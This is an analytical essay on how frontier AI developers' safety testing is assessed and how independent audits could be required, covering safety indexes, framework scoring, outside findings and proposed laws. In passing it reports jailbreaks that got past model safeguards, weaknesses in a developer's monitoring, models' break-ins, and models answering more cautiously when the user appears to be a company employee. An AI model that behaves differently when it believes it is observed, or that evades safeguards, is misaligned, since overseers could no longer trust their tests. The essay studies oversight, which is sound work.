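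Much of the public record comes from the developers. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that the developers had run 68% of them internally.

Reviewers can't easily tell bad practice from poor disclosure. For example, the institute could not assess how much companies invest in protecting their models' weights, because companies rarely publish this. A company with excellent but secret security would get no credit for it.

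Whether a company answered the survey may have affected its grade. In December 2025, Meta was the only American company that did not answer. By the summer edition, Meta had started answering and rose from a D to a D+, while xAI had stopped and fell from a D to an F. Reviewers also marked xAI down for other reasons, including reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to produce sexual images of minors, so readers can't tell how much of its drop came from the missing answers.

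Readers cannot recalculate the grades. The institute set no fixed weights, which let the reviewers judge for themselves what mattered. One might have cared most about bug bounties and another about uplift trials. The institute also keeps their individual grades confidential, so a C+ could mean that they all thought a company was slightly above average, or that some rated it highly and others poorly.

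### A publisher with a cause

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter rules on AI. In *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, Kulp (2025) quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as wanting "an FDA for AI", under which companies would have to convince experts that a model was safe before selling it. The institute has also recruited public figures to sign a statement opposing work that could lead to superintelligence.

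The institute's views affect what its index measures. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. A developer could reasonably decline to endorse the statement and still test its models well. If reviewers weighted all ten indicators equally, these two would make up a fifth of one domain, or about 3% of the overall grade. That is too little to explain why most companies did badly, but it could decide a case as close as OpenAI's.

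The institute also chose the panel, and some of the reviewers hold strong public views. David Krueger, one of the seven, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Strong views don't make their grades wrong, since someone who has studied the evidence may have good reason to be alarmed. The grades show little sign of favouritism towards the institute's past supporters. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Elon Musk supported the institute early on, and his company xAI received a failing grade.

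The institute says it wants the index to create reputational pressure. Tegmark told Kulp that companies had begun to take the index more seriously, and cited Google's greater openness about its whistleblower policy as an example of improvement. But a company under this pressure may find it easier to publish a policy than to make its models harder to misuse.

Few companies have publicly answered the criticism in detail. After the December 2025 edition, Google DeepMind said it would keep improving safety and governance "at pace with capabilities". OpenAI said it shares its frameworks, evaluations and research to help raise industry standards, and that it continuously strengthens its protections, according to The American Bazaar. xAI sent an apparently automated reply, "Legacy media lies". In these replies, no company disputed a particular grade or offered evidence that the reviewers had missed.

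### Scoring the written policies

Stelling and colleagues avoided some of these problems by assessing only companies' safety frameworks. In December 2025, they scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from older high-risk industries. The criteria fall into four dimensions, and each counts for a quarter of the overall score:

- identifying risks
- analysing risks and setting limits
- reducing risks
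- governance, meaning who decides and who checks

A company can score 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on each criterion. It scores 0% if its framework doesn't mention the subject and 100% if the framework meets the highest possible standard. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The researchers weighted the criteria within each dimension by how important they thought each one was.

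Anthropic came first with an average of 34%, scoring 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on the four dimensions. OpenAI scored 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

One criterion is whether a framework commits the company to having third parties replicate its evaluations. OpenAI scored 25%, meaning its framework partly addresses the subject but gives few details. Anthropic scored 50%. The criterion makes up 30% of the score for a small group of related criteria, so a perfect score on it would raise OpenAI's score for that group by 22.5 points (0.3 × 75). OpenAI's overall score would rise far less, because the group is only part of one dimension.

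The low totals partly reflect a demanding standard. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and note that other industries took decades to develop such practices. A fairer target might be 54%, the score a company would get by matching the best commitment any competitor has made on each criterion. That is three times the median score.

The gap is widest for governance, where copying competitors would raise the median company's score from 20% to 75%. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Immature AI science is an unlikely explanation for these weaknesses, because a company can appoint an auditor without new research.

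Readers can check these scores far more easily than the index's grades. The researchers published quotations and reasons for all 780 combinations of company and criterion, so anyone who thinks OpenAI deserved 50% for replication can look up the passage and dispute the score.

Most of the researchers worked at SaferAI, which, as they disclose, had also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi. G42 came third with 24%, ahead of Google DeepMind and Meta. A company advised by people who know the criteria will probably write a document that meets more of them, so the researchers did not necessarily score G42 generously. This shows that a company can raise its score by getting help with the writing, whether or not its practices improve.

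### Does a written policy predict practice?

A company may not keep the commitments in its safety framework. xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. An earlier draft of the framework had set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version, which it published in August.

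A framework can also promise less than the developer does. OpenAI's 25% score for replication is probably fair if replication is defined strictly, since outsiders seldom repeat its tests exactly, but it understates how much outside testing OpenAI arranges. The index's reviewers ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment partly because it worked with a variety of outside testers. They described Anthropic, whose written commitment on replication was better than OpenAI's, as having "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". The comparison is rough because replication is only one kind of outside testing and the reviewers looked at more recent evidence.

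The scores also don't measure whether a promised process is any good. A company could get full marks for defining a threshold and set it so high that no model would reach it before doing serious harm. It could commit to an outside audit and then hire an incompetent auditor.

Scores also go out of date. The study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Anthropic has since replaced it with version 3.0, so the 34% score is for promises the company no longer makes in the same form.

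Testing whether high scores predict good behaviour would require scoring many companies and later comparing what they did. Twelve companies are too few for a reliable answer, and the cases above are mixed. The scores are more useful for showing what a company has committed itself to do, which matters in places like California, where a company can be fined for breaking its framework.

### Counting what companies did with outside findings

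A more direct way to judge whether outside evaluations have an effect is to take a problem that outsiders found and check what the company did about it. Casper, Singh and colleagues did this in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026. OpenAI says that outside assessments protect against blind spots, but they can do so only if the company acts on the results.

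The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings. They first kept the 211 adverse findings that were based on tests or other empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might be a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks. They then narrowed these to the 179 that met their preset criteria for significant risk.

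For 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. To count, a response had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company explicitly attributed to the finding.

Using the developers' frameworks to decide what counts as a hazard was a good choice, because a company can't easily dismiss a danger that the industry itself has named. But it probably leaves out much ordinary misuse, such as fraud, which the frameworks mostly don't cover.

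The 86% can include findings that companies acted on, because it counts three kinds of response the same as doing nothing. A company might fix a jailbreak without announcing it, to avoid telling attackers what to try on other models. It might include the fix in its next model without crediting the people who found the problem. It might also respond publicly, but in a way the researchers considered too vague or too weak.

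If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, 77 of the 179 findings (43%) would remain unfixed. Companies would have dealt with a majority of the findings if they had quietly fixed at least 65 of the 154. Nobody outside the companies knows how many they quietly fixed.

The choice of reports may also have affected the result. The study did not count flaws that a tester reported privately and the company fixed without either of them publishing anything. It also left out problems found by other companies. Anthropic publicly described the classifier it built to block the technique Amazon's researchers had used on Fable 5, which looks like the kind of response the study required, but the study counted only findings from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations. Companies also had less time to respond to recent findings, with at most three and a half months to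 act on a finding from August 2026 before the study came out.

Some useful responses don't fit the definition. Better evidence in a risk report, for example, can improve later decisions, but it isn't a mitigation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) took into account changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to its risk report, and METR published it alongside a review of the report as it had stood in April.

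The study covers reports from government institutes like UK AISI, where Casper once did a research residency. He may be inclined to think that companies should pay more attention to these institutes' findings. This possible bias is less of a concern than it would be for an unexplained grade, because the study publishes its definitions and counts.

Even with these allowances, the result is a serious criticism. Companies are quick to publicise their work with outside testers, and they could often credit a tester with prompting a fix with little downside, because they could say that they had closed a weakness without describing how it worked. If they were routinely fixing serious problems, there would probably be public evidence of this for more than 25 of the 179 findings.

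A documented fix may still not work. UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), it could not properly test the final configuration of the safeguards, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word that they were effective. Transformer adds that companies have no obligation to listen to testers.

Testers could settle many of the uncertain cases by repeating the original attack on the company's current models to see whether the problem remains in that form. If the attack failed, they still couldn't be sure the company had fixed the problem because of the finding.

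Governments did little better than the companies at acting on findings. The Belfer Center study found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases led to binding action.

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Stein-Perlman wrote that he did not expect the results of companies' own evaluations to have much effect on their safeguards or release decisions. OpenAI later delayed Astra and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which is good evidence against the broadest version of that view. But both decisions rested largely on OpenAI's own tests, so they don't show that the company would act the same way on bad findings from outsiders.

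### Where the methods agree

The index and the framework scores both put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, and the assessors behind both criticise companies for vague thresholds. This agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent assessments would give, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators for its safety frameworks domain and drew on evidence that SaferAI supplied, although its reviewers did their own grading. Google DeepMind did better than Meta in the index, which also considers research and published test results, but Meta's framework scored a point higher because it described threats and monitoring more explicitly.

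The table shows how much each method can contribute to the four questions about sufficiency.

| Question | AI Safety Index | Framework scores | Count of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity: do the tests measure the real risk? | Partly, through experts' opinions of the published methods | No, only whether the company promises sound methods | Only where an outside finding contradicts the company's tests |
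| Effectiveness: do the safeguards work? | A little, through public benchmarks and known incidents | No | Shows particular failures, but not how common they are |
| Credibility: can outsiders check the claims? | Yes for disclosure, but not for whether the claims are true | Yes for whether a promise is precise enough to check | Yes for whether companies document their fixes |
| Consequence: do bad results change decisions? | Partly, by recording broken or weakened commitments | Only what the company says it will do | Most directly, but it misses unannounced fixes |

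All three methods are much better for judging credibility than effectiveness. A reader could not have used any of them to predict that AISI would partly get past Fable 5's safeguards within hours, because only someone attacking the system could find that out.

All three most strongly support the finding that outsiders have little power to check developers or make them respond. The index's reviewers found almost no independent review of companies' tests, Stelling and colleagues found few commitments to independent oversight, and Casper and colleagues found few documented responses. All three relied on public evidence, so they could have missed what companies do privately. That is a serious problem for counting fixes, which a company may have good reason to keep quiet. It is much less serious for independent review, because a company that had paid for a thorough outside audit and passed it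 would almost certainly have said so.

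## Proposals for independent checking, and the case for self-testing

One way to give outsiders more power over developers is to require regular audits. Many developers and some officials reply that companies should keep doing most of the testing themselves. Several of their arguments are strong enough that any system of outside checks has to address them.

### The case for leaving testing to developers

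The most common argument for self-testing is that developers know their systems best. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) quotes a White House official who said that the companies have the most expertise and understand what they are expected to do under the government's voluntary framework. The record partly supports this. Only Anthropic could have built a probe that reads Claude's activations, and few outsiders could have retrained gpt-oss as thoroughly as OpenAI did. But OpenAI's staff let ExploitGym continue after the June alert despite the company's expertise, and one METR researcher found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring that Anthropic had missed. Developers should probably design and run most tests, but knowing their systems well doesn't make them good judges of their own mistakes.

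Testing by insiders may also produce slightly misleading results. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The models tended to respond more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI company employee. The effects were small on average, but a developer that relied on its own staff to test refusals could overestimate how cautious the model is with other users.

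Developers can also test a model every night while they train it, whereas METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, who support audits, warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. A yearly inspection would therefore be a poor substitute for internal testing. Outsiders with continuing access could keep up much better, though Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that hosting them takes staff time and may slow other work.

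Developers also have to protect trade secrets and dangerous information, and the theft of a key from METR shows that evaluators can be a weak point. Charnock and colleagues argue that a company can show evaluators sensitive material under stronger physical controls in its own offices than it can remotely. The company can supervise them and limit what they take away. These controls address most of the risk, although evaluators can still remember secrets they have seen.

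Another argument for self-testing is that a developer whose model helped someone commit mass murder could expect lawsuits and lost customers, so even a selfish one has reason to test carefully. This pressure is weakest for the worst disasters, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. A company worth $100 billion would bear at most a tenth of the cost of a $1 trillion disaster. And a company's reputation suffers only if people find out what happened. Anthropic itself took months to discover its models' break-ins.

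Insurance could strengthen the incentive for audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments buy frontier AI only from companies whose insurance explicitly covers AI risks. An insurer would then have a reason to ask for an audit, because its own money would be at stake.

The shortage of qualified outsiders is the hardest objection to answer. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. Many commercial firms evaluate AI, but Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations focus on performance and leave out, for example, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities.

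A legal duty to hire auditors would attract more people to the work, but training them takes time. If the duty came too soon, companies would hire whoever was available, and the public might trust unreliable audits. The shortage of auditors is a good reason to phase audits in and to let small specialist groups share the work.

### What makes a checker independent

Financial auditing shows what can happen when a company chooses and pays its own checker. Enron, an American energy company that had hidden large debts in affiliated partnerships, collapsed in December 2001. The year before, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from consulting and other work, and a critical audit would have put both sources of income at risk.

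Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and moved the job of hiring the auditor from executives to a committee of independent directors. It also created a board to inspect auditors, though companies still pay for their own audits.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives a better idea of how common the problem is than a single scandal can. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied pollution audits of industrial plants. Plants normally chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and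 remeasured some of the emissions as a check. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear which mattered most. It is also easier to recheck a chimney's emissions than a judgement about whether a model could help make a new pathogen. Still, the auditors came from the same profession in both groups, so better incentives were enough to make their reports more honest.

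The nuclear industry has a stricter system. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at power plants, and federal rules give them the same access as plant employees. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised their evaluators similar access. Plant operators fund most of the commission's budget through compulsory fees, but this does little to compromise the inspectors because an operator can't choose its inspector or stop paying after a bad report. The commission can also order a reactor to shut down.

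Inspectors who spend years in one place may come to see the staff as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that embedding auditors in AI companies would be "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." The nuclear commission limits this risk by moving its inspectors between sites. That would be difficult in AI, which has so few qualified people.

Personal ties can matter as well as fees. Curi reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to a researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. That timing makes any influence on the report unlikely, but conflict-of-interest rules should also cover families and future employers.

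### Grading how much an audit can prove

A company could call itself "independently audited" after a week of remote tests or after a year of close inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference clear.

Brundage and colleagues consider level 1 the best of current practice. At that level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. At level 2, auditors need more confidential information and assess the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes decisions about safety. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

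By this standard, METR's ten-day assessment of Mythos 5.1 would probably count as level 1, since it depended mainly on Anthropic's own information. The embedded assessments had some of the access that level 2 requires, but only for a narrow part of each company's work.

The proposed audits would cover deliberate misuse, models' own misconduct, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Their conclusions would lapse when an important assumption stopped being true. For example, an audit's conclusions about Fable 5's original safeguards might have lapsed in August, when Anthropic loosened the restrictions on biology.

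Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay, but they don't settle who should. They also want standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. The audits themselves couldn't stop a release, so their influence would depend on insurers, investors, regulators or government buyers insisting on a good result.

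Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that could win audit work, such as the product-testing company UL Solutions. They may well be right that audits are needed, but they have an interest in how large the audit market becomes.

### What Illinois, Europe and Congress would require

The measures below give outsiders very different jobs. In each case, the developer would find the outsider and normally pay for the work.

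| Measure | What the outsider judges | How often | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Whether the developer complied with the law, and how good its internal controls are | Every year from 2028 | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU code of practice | What the model can do and how risky it is | For new models, with exceptions | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
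| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Whether the developer followed its own framework | Every year | Fines of up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Whether the developer's protections are adequate | At least every six months | The same fines, and possible suspension of a model |

Illinois was the first American state to require such audits. The law, signed on 6 July 2026, applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". No such standards exist yet for AI, according to Krywko, so someone will have to write them before 2028. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

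The Illinois auditor can't block a release. The larger fine is at most 0.6% of a year's revenue for any company the law covers, so publication may worry companies more than the fines do. A more basic weakness is that the auditor checks only compliance, so it could truthfully approve a company with a vague framework and poor safeguards.

According to Charnock and colleagues, developers that sign the European code must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" evaluate their models. A developer is exempt if its model is about as safe as, or safer than, an earlier one that has been fully assessed, or if it looked for qualified evaluators in good time and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

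Both exceptions are reasonable, but they could excuse developers from outside testing when it is most needed. One depends on a comparison with an earlier model, which relies largely on the developer's own evidence. The other exempts developers when evaluators are scarce, which gives them less reason to help end the shortage.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July by six members of the U.S. House of Representatives from both parties, would go furthest. It would require a yearly compliance audit for developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would also need a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department.

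The licensed verifier would judge whether the company's protections are adequate, which a compliance audit doesn't do. Under the bill, protections are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This at least gives verifiers a standard that the company didn't write, but it leaves them wide discretion, because someone who expected a model to cure several diseases could accept a considerable risk of disaster.

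Some of the bill's rules should make checkers more independent. The bill would bar a compliance auditor and its client from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the result. Verifiers would send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't suppress or soften a report before the government saw it. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be poorly protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. That would give it a strong reason to report faults. But the developer would still choose its verifier, which the Gujarat experiment suggests is a mistake.

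Licensed verifiers would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except in cases of wilful misconduct. Small organisations might refuse the work without this protection. But victims of a careless assessment would have no claim against the verifier, so the threat of losing the licence would have to be the main incentive for verifiers to be careful.

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the secretary could then restrict or suspend the model, including its use inside the company, for up to 45 days under a provisional order or 90 days under a final one. The secretary could renew a final order only with fresh findings. This would give the secretary real power over a release, but a politician might be too reluctant or too eager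 to use it.

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on these subjects, and the summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of those it targets. CBS News reports in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that OpenAI supports the bill. A single national law would bring OpenAI closer scrutiny but spare it from following several state laws.

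The bill's prospects are poor in the short term. In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page showed no action since the bill was referred to two House committees in July. Later that month, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

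### A standards body and a voluntary accord

The industry has also discussed regulating itself. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks between leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a standards body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He proposed an American-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers.

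FINRA is a private non-profit organisation funded by the brokerage firms it regulates. It writes rules, inspects firms and can fine or expel them. These powers have force because federal law requires most firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises its work.

A similar body for AI could pay well enough to attract experts, test every company's models in the same way and keep each company's secrets from the others. But unless the law made membership compulsory, a company could leave after a bad result, which would give it much the same influence over the body as a client has over an auditor it can replace. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testing also needs mandatory repairs and a clear division of responsibility, or it may become "a checkbox exercise."

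For now, the American government is relying on companies' promises. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the Trump administration that originally had no deadlines. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each has promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December. By then, each should also have an internal team to monitor model safety and a published timetable for technical controls. The companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review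 compliance.

The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Oddly, the companies have to hire their auditors a month before the standards for the controls are due. A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. It is unclear whether Faculty, which Anthropic already pays to evaluate it, would count.

The accord could still do some good, because auditors who start work in early 2027 will have a year to develop their methods before the Illinois requirement begins. How much the public learns will depend on what the auditors may publish. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company could remove proprietary or security-sensitive material from its evaluators' reports but could not remove a finding for being unfavourable. Edwards doubts that this distinction will be maintained, and expects redaction decisions to be political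 and commercial.

Voluntary arrangements may not last. Ough (2026) notes in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* that OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" safety unit in 2023 and dissolved it within a year. He suggests that Amodei's promise may last longer because it could help prevent new laws. If so, companies will have less reason to keep it once such laws seem unlikely.

### Protecting researchers nobody hired

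Audits and licensed verifiers don't help independent researchers who find flaws using ordinary accounts. Trying to break a model's safeguards may violate the developer's terms of use, so honest researchers risk losing their accounts or even facing legal action. Some will decide not to look for flaws, or not to report what they find.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and colleagues, argues that AI lags far behind software security in handling flaw reports from outsiders. It recommends standard report forms, disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal action (known as a safe harbour), and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. Sharing matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on others.

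This proposal would be among the cheapest. Developers would mainly pay staff to read and act on the reports, and the researchers would often work unpaid. The researchers couldn't force a company to fix anything, however. In software security, researchers often put some pressure on companies by setting a date after which they will publish, but publishing a jailbreak that reveals how to make a weapon could do more harm than the company's delay. Researchers could instead send such reports to a government institute, which could check whether the fix works.

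The main difficulty is that researchers and attackers behave alike until the researcher reports the flaw. Brundage and colleagues would therefore protect only people who follow established good practice, and would word the protection so that people who are harmed still have a legal remedy. A sensible rule might require researchers to report a flaw promptly, keep dangerous answers private and avoid real targets. Automated monitoring might still ban researchers who follow the rule, but the developer could restore their accounts after reading the report.

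The FRONTIER Act's immunity covers licensed verifiers, so it wouldn't protect these researchers. Bug bounties give people permission to attack a model, but OpenAI's permanent biology programme accepts only approved applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement. A safe harbour could also protect someone who came across a flaw outside any programme and wanted to tell the public it existed without explaining how to exploit it.
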